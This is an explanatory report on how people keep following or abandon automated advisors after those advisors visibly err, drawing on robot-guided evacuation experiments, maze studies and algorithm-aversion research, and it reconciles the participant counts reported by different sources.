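# Over-reliance on automated advisors in high-stakes situations after they have visibly erred

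## What does it mean to rely too much on an advisor that has erred?

An automated advisor is a machine that recommends an action that a person can accept or reject. Examples include a cockpit alert, a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, a robot pointing to an exit and a chatbot answering a question about a drug dose. People over-rely on such a machine when they follow its advice more than the available evidence about its accuracy warrants. The opposite failure is ignoring a machine that deserves to be followed. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse. In experiments since then, some people have kept following a machine after watching it fail, as in a well-known staged fire evacuation with a guide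 robot. Others have stopped using a machine after seeing it err, even though it would still do better than they do, a pattern called algorithm aversion.

It is hard to tell whether people who keep following an advisor that has erred are making a mistake or a sensible choice. For *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid them about two dollars to navigate a maze on a computer screen, with up to a dollar more for getting out quickly, and offered a robot as a guide. In one version the robot guided badly, and participants could see time pass and their bonus shrink as they followed it. They then chose whether to use the robot in a second maze, on the same terms. Participants tended to report that they trusted the robot less, yet decisions to follow it fell by only 30%. From participants'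 comments, the researchers concluded that those who had lost trust kept using the robot because they thought it was better than no guidance. Whether they were wrong depends on how good the robot was likely to be in the second maze and how well they would have done alone.

### Trust, reliance and two ways of going wrong

Trust is what a person believes or reports about an advisor. Wagner and colleagues define it as a belief that the other party will act so as to reduce one's risk. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Reliance is acting on the advice. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a machine to save time or reduce their workload, and neither motive requires much faith in it. In a second version of the maze experiment, presented as an emergency with 30 seconds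 to get a simulated character out alive, decisions to follow the machine fell by 50% after one failure, roughly in line with reported trust. Reported trust therefore predicted behaviour in this version of the maze but not in the other, so a study that measures only trust cannot establish whether people would have followed the machine.

Automation bias is the use of a machine's advice as a substitute for checking other available information. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability justifies. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, instead uses "automation bias" for the belief that technology is more capable than it is, which this report treats as a matter of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a continuum in how doctors might check a machine's advice. At one end, the doctor works out some possible diagnoses before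 looking at the machine's suggestion, weighs it alongside the other findings, and investigates further if they conflict. At the other end, the doctor starts from the machine's suggestion and defers to it whenever their own view differs. Sánchez does not claim to have observed doctors dividing into these two groups.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice when other available information contradicts it. For example, a ship's officer holds course because the electronic chart shows deep water, even though the depth sounder shows the bottom rising. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The officer would make this error if the collision alarm stayed silent as a fishing boat crossed the bow, and the officer didn't look out the window, where the boat's lights were visible.

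A visible error is a mistake by the advisor that the person sees and can recognise as a mistake, either directly or through feedback, meaning information from outside the advisor that shows whether its advice was right. Wrong advice gives the person something to compare with the outcome, but a missed alarm may not. If an officer's alarm fails to sound one night and no harm results, the officer will go on thinking it works.

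### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the follow rate, the share of all final decisions that match the machine's advice, but it also counts decisions where the person had already reached the same answer alone. In a made-up example, an ambulance dispatcher sorts 100 calls into urgent and not urgent, first alone and then again after seeing a program's verdict. She and the program initially agree on 70 calls, and she switches to the program's answer on 12 of the other 30. Her follow rate is 82%, but she had reached 70 of those 82 answers on her own. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which she adopts the program's answer, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements because the final decision gives no clear sign of reliance when person and machine already agree.

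For numerical advice there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the dispatcher expects an ambulance to take 10 minutes, the program estimates 20, and she settles on 16, the weight is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.6, meaning she moved six tenths of the way to the program's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate.

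Switch rates also need to be corrected for changes of mind that have nothing to do with the advice. Someone who is nearly guessing may give a different answer the second time whatever the machine recommends. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) set a baseline for questions with two possible answers. If a person's confidence in the first answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of switching without any influence is (1 − c)/2. This chance falls from one half for a person who is wholly unsure to zero for one who is certain. A dispatcher with a confidence of 0.2 would switch on 40% of disagreements by chance alone, which is the figure in the example, so her switch rate would not be evidence that the program had influenced her.

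The correction matters in their first experiment. Undergraduates discussed five questions on science, logic and probability, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a given answer. They saw the correct answer after every conversation, could always keep their first answer, and risked only being wrong on a quiz. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one on which the student had been unsure, and the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. Average confidence on that question was 21%, which puts the chance baseline at about 40%. Students whose chatbot had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still switched 61% of the time, which is well above chance but a smaller effect than 61% measured against zero.

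If students switched answers more often than chance, the advice influenced them, but that doesn't show it influenced them too much. The chatbot happened to be right on the fifth question for about half of them. Still, the chatbot had been wrong on all four earlier questions, each with two possible answers, which is if anything a reason to keep one's own answer. A student who had learned from that record should therefore have switched less often than chance.

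None of these measures records whether anyone checked the advice. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome measures in general cannot separate a user who weighed the advice and accepted it from one who complied blindly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and noted that most score each interaction by itself, leaving the growth or decay of reliance over time little explored. This gap makes it hard to know how an error affects the next decision.

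### Following a machine and over-relying on it

Many studies measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. About ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were based on this idea. The method is easy to apply, but it counts people as over-reliant even when they had reached the same wrong answer before seeing any advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to grading reliance by its outcome, because nobody can then know whether it was appropriate until the result is in. By that standard, a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and had bad luck was wrong to go. Two loan applications with identical details and identical machine advice would call for opposite responses to the advice if one borrower later repaid and the other defaulted. The paper proposes grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the person had reason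 to expect the machine to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should take the machine's answer, and that choice is still appropriate on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from their own. It then computes how often a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would choose the machine's answer. A person over-relies if they choose it more often than that, and under-relies if they choose it less often.

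Their definition also separates relying too much on advice and being unable to tell good advice from bad, which the simpler, standard count combines. Imagine that a rational dispatcher would side with the program in 15 of the 30 disagreements. A real dispatcher also sides with it 15 times, but in the wrong 15 cases. She accepts a lot of bad advice, even though she relies on the program exactly as often as she should. She can't tell its good advice from its bad, and telling her to trust it less wouldn't help her do so. Guo and colleagues think that combining the two problems explains a contradiction in the literature. Teams of a person and a machine often do worse than the machine alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more, yet by the standard count most of the loss comes from following it too much.

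The strategy-based definition is better for judging people after an error because it depends on what they could have known when they chose. But applying it requires someone to establish what the evidence warranted, which is feasible in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the machine's accuracy, and much harder after an accident. The definition also describes a rate over many decisions, so following bad advice once rarely proves over-reliance.

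### What one error should do to a belief

A simple calculation shows how much a single failure ought to matter. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe a belief about an unknown success rate. Its two parameters, α and β, track past successes and failures, and the expected success rate is α/(α + β). Each success adds to α and each failure adds to β. If every event adds exactly 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.

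Suppose two people both believe that a guide is right 95% of the time. One has long experience with the guide, so their belief is Beta(19, 1), equivalent to 19 successes in 20 trips. The other has little more than a first impression, so their belief is Beta(1.9, 0.1), equivalent to only two trips. Each also knows a route of their own that is safe 80% of the time. The guide then fails, once or several times in a row.

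| Failures in a row | Belief held firmly, Beta(19, 1) | Belief held weakly, Beta(1.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 38% |
| 4 | 79% | 32% |

Both people began with an estimate of 95% and saw the same error. The experienced person's estimate falls to 19/21, about 90%, and following the guide is still the better choice. The newcomer's falls to 1.9/3, about 63%, and they should take their own route. An observer who knew only that both had watched the guide fail and that one of them followed it again could not tell which had behaved sensibly. The experienced person's estimate would drop below 80% only after four failures in a row, counting this one. The newcomer would now need to see three successes in a row for theirs to rise back above 80%.

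Real people do not seem to weigh an advisor's failures and successes equally. Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who flew four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detection was 70% to 90% reliable. Participants could inspect the pictures themselves but had to divide their time between the two tasks, and they could earn a bonus of up to five dollars. For most of them, a failure changed reported trust more than a success did. In the worked example, one failure would have to count as nearly four before the experienced person should abandon the guide. A heavier weight would produce something like algorithm aversion, while a weight near zero would keep the newcomer following the guide when they ought to stop.

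Comparing 90% with 80% also assumes that mistakes are equally harmful whether people follow the guide or their own judgment. If the guide's mistakes lead them into smoke and their own only lose them a minute, they may be better off relying on their own judgment, even though it is right less often.

The calculation also assumes that the earlier error is evidence about the present task. A robot that wanders on the way to a meeting room may still be able to lead people to the exits, and people who saw it wander may reasonably treat the two jobs as different. Suppose the newcomer thinks the old failure bears on the new task only a fifth as much as a failure at the task itself would. Then it adds 0.2 to β, the estimate is 1.9/2.2, or about 86%, and following the robot is right again. A failure can also matter more than the calculation allows, because the model assumes that the machine has a constant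 success rate and fails only by chance. If the failure reveals a broken sensor or an out-of-date map, the old record is no longer a good guide to the machine's reliability, and even the experienced person's 19 successes should count for very little.

The other assumption is that the person has an alternative and knows it. In Wagner and colleagues' account of trust, someone who sees no other option is not really deciding to trust, even if an onlooker would describe it that way. If the newcomer had no 80% route and had to choose between two unmarked corridors, one of which led out, a guide that is right 63% of the time would be better than guessing. Following it would then be the better choice, even after watching it fail. The participants in the second maze may have reasoned this way.

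## Do people follow a guide robot in a fire after watching it fail?

The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led people to a meeting room, and the researchers staged a fire while those people were inside. All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot out, although half of them had seen it guide badly minutes before. The result surprised the researchers because a single failure had put many people off using a robot in their earlier experiments on a computer screen.

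### The staged fire

Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the real purpose of the study. They asked each volunteer to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot drove straight there. For others, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, so the detour was deliberate.

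The volunteers sat in the conference room with the door closed, filling in a survey about robots and reading an unrelated magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with two white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

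The robot's earlier error was visible, and Wagner and colleagues write in their 2018 review that most participants reported recognising it and followed the robot anyway. The volunteers got no feedback on whether the exit it now pointed to was a good one, so the walk to the room was their only evidence of its competence. They faced an alarm and smoke but had no fixed deadline, and nobody was in real danger.

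The researchers also ran smaller exploratory conditions with different failures. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. According to Computerworld, five volunteers saw it break down, and all five followed it in the emergency.

In another condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Gizmodo (2016) reported that of the six people who faced this choice, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two turned round and left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

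Robinette told the magazine R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the known groups leaves five people in a further condition. Four of them must have followed the robot, and one must have left by the marked exit. The press release and news reports do not explain what the robot did differently for these five.

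| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, good guidance first | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Main comparison, detour first | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Experimenter said it had broken down | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remaining condition (by subtraction) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

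These counts explain most of the conflict between the published totals. The paper's abstract covers the 26 people in the main comparison, and the press release covers all 42 participants. Wagner and colleagues divide the same 42 into 13 people whose robot had not failed, all of whom followed it, and 29 whose robot had failed, 27 of whom (93%) "followed or stood by" it. The second group reaches 29 only if it includes the 13 people who saw the detour and all 16 in the exploratory conditions. The 93% therefore combines several kinds of failure and includes two people who did not go anywhere.

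The counts still differ by one person. If three people left by the marked exit, as Robinette told the magazine, then 26 of the 29 stayed with the robot, not 27. Two other claims in the news coverage are harder to reconcile with the rest. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) gives the number of people who started the test as 30, which matches none of the groups, and Computerworld wrongly reported that all 26 people in the main comparison had seen the robot go to the wrong room.

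### How much the staged fire can show

The groups were small. If one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot after such a detour, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18. The five people who heard that the robot had broken down provide even weaker evidence. If four in ten people would refuse after hearing this, everyone in a group of five would follow about 8% of the time.

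The statement was also a weak warning. It described what had happened on the walk, and when the volunteers next saw the robot, it was lit up, pointing and apparently working. They could reasonably have supposed that someone had fixed it. The result therefore does not show that people would ignore a warning that the robot's directions were unreliable at that moment. Other experiments have tested this more directly.

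It is also unclear whether the people who followed the robot after its detour were over-relying on it. Smoke filled the hallway they had entered by. Gizmodo pointed out that they may have assumed the robot was sending them to the best exit because the other one was close to the fire. A building's emergency robot could plausibly have information about the fire's location that a person who had just stepped out of a closed room could not.

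On the other hand, people in evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, according to research mentioned in Georgia Tech's press release. All 26 people in the main comparison instead turned away from the entrance they knew on the advice of a robot they had met minutes earlier.

The dark room is the clearest case of over-reliance. The volunteers could see the robot's mistake when they had to choose, the mistake concerned the evacuation itself, and they knew another way out, but four of the six did not take it. Still, more people stopped relying on the robot in this condition than in any other. The volunteers seem to have paid more attention to whether its current directions made sense than to how it had performed on the walk.

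### The same robot problem on a screen

The on-screen experiments were run first, although the main paper on them appeared later. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports the full results of the two maze experiments described earlier, one with a cash bonus and one with a simulated character's survival at stake. Participants could refuse the robot before either maze and go alone.

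The robot behaved in one of three ways. It led straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered and got there in about 90, or drove to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. It did the same in the second maze, though participants did not know beforehand that it would. In the bonus version, a $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the survival version, a countdown ended the round after 60 seconds according to the 2017 paper, or 30 according to the 2018 review. Both versions put participants under time pressure and gave them immediate feedback on the robot's guidance, but participants could lose at most a small bonus or a game.

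The researchers had some difficulty making the robot's failures obvious to participants. When a robot circled an obstacle in pilot tests, participants needed several loops to realise that anything was wrong. When it searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it kept driving into a wall, participants did not understand that it was stuck. The researchers dropped all these failures from the main experiments and kept two others, the roundabout route and the dead end, which had almost the same effect as each other on people's choices.

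In each version, the researchers analysed 90 people who had chosen the robot for the first maze. The robot guided 30 of them well and 60 badly. The following counts for the second maze come from the paper's summaries of participants' comments.

| Second maze | Bonus version | Survival version |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Used it again after bad guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
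| Of those 42 and 31, said they trusted it | 22 | 21 |
| Of those 42 and 31, did not say so | 20 | 10 |

Bad guidance reduced reported trust by 53% in both versions, while use of the robot fell by 30% in the bonus version and 50% in the survival version. But in the bonus version, some people also stopped using a robot that had guided them well, often because they wanted to try the maze themselves. Use of the good and bad robots differed by only 13 percentage points in the second bonus maze, which could easily be due to chance. In the survival version the gap was 47 points, far too large to be due to chance. There is therefore strong evidence that the failure changed behaviour when a simulated life was at stake, but little clear evidence that it did when the stake was a cash bonus.

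The number of people who went back to a bad robot and said they trusted it was almost the same in the two versions, 22 and 21. The number who went back without saying they trusted it fell from 20 to 10, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in how many people went back. Not all of these people actively distrusted the robot, since some answered that trust had played no part in their decision.

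Judging by the comments in the original paper, the reason mentioned earlier, that a poor guide is better than none, played a smaller role. Of the 20 people in the bonus version who went back to a bad robot without reporting trust, 12 were curious and only two thought it did better than they would alone. This reason was more common among people who still said they trusted the robot, seven of whom gave it. Another six of the 42 who went back had not realised that the robot had performed badly, so for them the error was not visible.

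Going back to the robot could also be a sensible bet. Before the first maze, the researchers showed everyone example results. People with a good robot typically earned about a dollar, people with a bad one earned about nothing, and people without a robot earned about 50 cents, so the robot is worth using if it has more than a 50% chance of being good. The survival version had the same threshold, because about half of the people in its examples survived without help.

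A person with the weakly held belief in the earlier table, Beta(1.9, 0.1), would put the robot's chance of success at 63% after one failure and should use it again. Someone who began at Beta(1.2, 0.8), or 60%, would lower their estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and should go alone. Both had reason to choose the robot the first time. Because the threshold was the same in both versions, this calculation does not explain why people abandoned the robot more often when survival was at stake. Curiosity may explain part of the difference, since people in the other version risked only a dollar by trying the robot again.

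The two versions differed in more than their stakes, however. The researchers ran them as separate experiments with different people. The survival version used a robot with an emergency sign and waving arms, called the maze a building, and asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency. Its participants were also more cautious from the start, with about 70% choosing the robot for the first maze, compared with 85% in the bonus version. Many of those who refused it said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

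### Why people behaved differently in the hallway

In the on-screen experiment, about half of the people who saw the robot fail in an emergency stopped using it. If people in the hallway experiment had behaved the same way, the chance of all 13 following the robot after its detour would have been about one in 8,000, so small group sizes cannot explain the difference. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say it is hard to know which setting is closer to what people would do in a real fire.

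People may have seen guiding them to a meeting and leading them out of a fire as different jobs, whereas in the mazes the robot failed at the same job it was about to do again. Wagner and colleagues consider this explanation. The difference between the tasks may have mattered, but another of their experiments shows that it cannot be the whole explanation. In a virtual office building, a robot got lost while guiding participants from the entrance to a meeting room. When an emergency began, it came back and asked whether they wanted it to guide them to an exit. The error was visible and of the same kind as in the physical building, and only a simulated life was at risk. Far fewer people followed the robot than when it had taken a direct route to the meeting room.

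In the virtual office, participants answered an on-screen question about whether they wanted the robot's help, so they had to consider refusing it. Nobody asked the participants in the hallway, who opened a door and saw smoke and a bright robot already pointing in one direction. In the survey afterwards, many of them said they had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these people may not have realised they had a choice.

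This explanation has better support than most because it rests on what participants reported and matches a real difference between the experiments. One weakness is that the volunteers had walked in through the marked doorway shortly before, so they knew about it even if they missed the sign. Two of the six people the robot directed to the dark room remembered or found the doorway. An experiment that asked people in the smoke to choose between the robot and the way they had come in would show how much the question matters.

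The researchers also suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Its label alone cannot have caused this, because the robot in the survival maze also carried an emergency sign and still lost about half its users after failing. The guide robot's physical presence may have mattered more. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over a video link. That experiment tested obedience to an odd instruction, without an emergency or an earlier failure.

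Politeness could have a similar effect. A researcher had asked the volunteers at the start to follow the robot, and some may have thought the request still applied. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had a home robot make an unusual request of participants, some of whom had seen it make errors. Robinette and colleagues report that participants still complied, even though there was no emergency to hurry them. They could have refused, and they had only to judge the request itself, not advice about how to escape danger. They may therefore have complied out of courtesy to the robot or its owners, without believing the robot was competent.

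People can help a machine they suspect is dangerous. In a study that Wagner and colleagues describe, a robot stood outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. The robot had made no earlier error and the people were not trying to escape, but the study is still a good reason not to assume that everyone who followed the robot in the hallway experiment trusted it.

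In the fire experiment, 81% of the volunteers indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. The researchers think these people worked out their answer from what they had just done. If so, their reports of trust are not separate evidence about why they followed the robot.

Stress may also explain why the volunteers followed the robot. In an emergency, people may become more passive and willing to accept instructions, or focus on the single most obvious route. Alternatively, the volunteers may have followed the robot because they didn't think there was an emergency, in which case following it would only mean a short walk. Several told the researchers that the danger was just part of the experiment, and others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

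Neither fear nor disbelief explains the results well by itself. Participants followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic, so strong fear was apparently not necessary. People playing a game at home knew their building was not on fire, yet many of them abandoned the robot. Disbelief would therefore explain the hallway result only in combination with something absent from the game, such as a researcher to please or a robot standing in the way.

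Volunteers who guessed that a hidden operator was steering the robot might have assumed that this person knew where the exits were, despite the robot's mistakes on the walk. One participant in the bonus maze gave a similar reason, saying that they trusted the programmers and not the robot. The 2018 review does not list a suspected operator among its possible explanations for the hallway result.

The most plausible explanation combines several factors. The robot was physically there and already pointing, nobody asked the volunteers to consider an alternative, and following it seemed to have little downside. If so, the earlier mistake had little effect because most people never compared following the robot with another option. The dark room fits this explanation, because the robot's direction was so odd that people had a reason to stop and look around. But the researchers did not vary these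 features one at a time, so this explanation remains an inference.

### Later evacuations

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner argues that neither screen-based studies nor ordinary laboratory studies can replace physical evacuations. He writes that people in an emergency tend to be tense, confused and pliable, and that they react to a robot without considering its performance. He concludes that researchers should check simulation results against tests with real robots in real buildings.

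*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the later physical experiments. The researchers set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, some alone and some in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. The abstract mentions no earlier mistake by the robot, so the figure measures people's willingness to follow a robot that has given them no reason for doubt, not their response to one that has erred. The percentage matches 101 of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, which suggests that the researchers left six people out of the calculation.

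*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a similar procedure in more detail. A robot led each person to a cubicle to read a paper, and an experimenter set off the smoke alarms four minutes after they sat down. The robot then directed them to a more distant, unfamiliar exit. It was supposed to guide them on the way in without getting lost. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), which reports on nearly seventy participants, people could also leave the way they had come. These researchers mainly wanted to record how evacuees move, including their speed, distance from the robot and reaction time to the alarm.

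These evacuations help to interpret the 2016 result, even though the robots in them made no errors. If about 95% of people follow a robot that has not failed, all 13 people in a group will follow it roughly half the time, so it is unsurprising that everyone in the staged fire's good-guidance group did. Leaving out the dark room, 22 of the 23 people (96%) who had seen the 2016 robot fail also followed it. The comparison is rough because the buildings, robots and procedures differed, but it suggests that the earlier failures made little difference and that people followed mostly because a robot was giving directions during an alarm.

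People do not always follow evacuation robots, though. Outside his own group's research, Wagner knew of only one evacuation test of a physical robot with human subjects, by Boukas and colleagues in 2015, in which the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. Wagner does not mention an earlier failure by that robot. He describes the test as part of work on the movement of crowds, where people can also follow one another, while the volunteers in the 2016 fire each met the robot alone. The gap between 12% and 95% is still a reason to be careful about applying the Georgia Tech result to a crowded building.

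Virtual reality may help connect experiments in real buildings with those on screens. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system that Wagner and others were developing because it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. With a headset, researchers could surround people with a threatening virtual fire and still vary the robot's earlier behaviour, the exit signs and how they present the choice of whether to follow the robot.

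In the announcement of his 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still held that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not. Evidence from the 2016 physical experiments that people do this after a visible failure comes from 29 people, and only the six at the dark room had to choose whether to follow directions that were plainly bad at the time.

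## When does a visible error make people stop following a machine?

The people who stopped following a faulty robot on a computer screen behaved much like participants in studies of algorithm aversion, most of which involve neither a robot nor an emergency.

In an early study, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from a computer program. They considered the program trustworthy at first, but distrusted it after watching it make mistakes, even when it made fewer than they did. Students who had heard why the program might go wrong trusted it and relied on it more, including when this was unwarranted. Nobody was in danger, and the students could always judge the photographs themselves.

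### Betting against a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the pattern in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five studies with 2,367 people. In the first study, participants acted as university admissions officers and used real application data to predict how business students had performed, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice round of 15 students, some participants saw the model's forecasts, some made their own, and some did both. After each forecast, they saw the student's true result. A control group skipped the practice.

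Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. The choice covered all ten students, so nobody could take the model's advice on one and ignore it on the next. The most anyone could lose was part of a $10 bonus.

The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, and the bonus rules differed. Studies 3a and 3b asked people to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. In Study 4, people chose between the model and another participant.

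The table covers people who saw both forecasters during practice and gives the average errors they saw. The last column compares them with people who had not seen the model's forecasts, using an estimate based on the paper's significance tests.

| Study | People | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, business students | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 40 points |
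| 2, different bonus rules | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles | no comparison group |
| 3a, airline passengers | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | about 13 points |
| 3b, larger repeat of 3a | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 15 points |
| 4, another person's forecasts | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 24 points |

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference in Study 3a could be due to chance.

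These participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount, although later writers often describe algorithm aversion as a reaction to a single error. In the student task, the model's record looked poor. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would give an average error of about 25 percentiles. The model did only slightly better than that, and the participants did slightly worse.

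Participants were also right to think less of the model after seeing it. In Study 1, people in the control group thought it would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts said 28%, and those who had seen both said 37%. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. Participants went wrong in comparing the model with themselves. They thought their own forecasts would come that close about 30% of the time, but the true figure was about 14%, and practice did little to lower their self-confidence. After seeing the model perform, people were about as confident in it as in themselves, and most of those who rated the two equally bet on the human.

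The fall was much smaller in the airline studies, where the model made about half as much error as the participants. This suggests that people are somewhat less likely to abandon a machine when they can see that it outperforms them, though those studies also used online workers and a single official forecast. Many people never abandoned the model. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

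People may forgive their own errors but not the machine's partly because they expect only people to improve. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies and concluded that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion.

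### Which mistakes cost the most

People can be especially likely to stop following a machine after it fails at an easy task. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid that missed easy targets for some participants and only difficult ones for others. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed the most help. They seem to have assumed that an aid that missed easy targets could not find harder ones. That would be a reasonable guess about a person, but machines do not always fail this way.

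Mistakes on easy tasks are also easier to see. Someone who cannot find a hidden target won't know that the aid missed it too unless they get feedback. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which errors on easy and hard tasks were equally visible. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw an AI tool's results on ten diagrams and a summary of its score. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded, or keep the money.

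Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy errors lowered what people said they expected from AI slightly more than hard errors did. The researchers attribute the similar bids to both patterns of failure being equally easy to learn. If so, part of the harm in the earlier target searches may have come from how noticeable the easy errors were.

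The number of errors had a clearer effect. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, a chance to use it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. People therefore relied on the tool too little, especially when it had failed only once. They also reacted too weakly to its errors, cutting their bids by only 6 cents when its value fell by 20. Some of the low bidding may have been sensible, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have done it badly.

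Misses and false alarms had similar effects in the 2006 target searches. Their effects may differ at work, because people usually notice a false alarm but can overlook a miss, as the ship's officer did when the collision alarm stayed silent. People may therefore keep using a machine that misses things longer than one that raises false alarms, even if the misses are more dangerous.

There is less evidence on early failures. The earlier calculation about a guide's record suggests they should matter more, because one failure should change someone's mind more when they have little experience of a machine. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* describes a study consistent with this, in which 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days with advice from an algorithm or a person. They used inaccurate advice less when it came from the algorithm, and this difference was large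 at first and then tended to shrink. But it could also have shrunk because people got used to bad advice.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed. They concluded that failures changed people's trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did, which agrees with the drone experiment described earlier.

### How reliance comes back

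People can return to a machine once it starts working again, even without an apology. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or with automatic controllers. Their trust fell when faults occurred and recovered gradually. Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the automatic controller against their confidence in doing the job by hand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the experiment as evidence that trust affects reliance.

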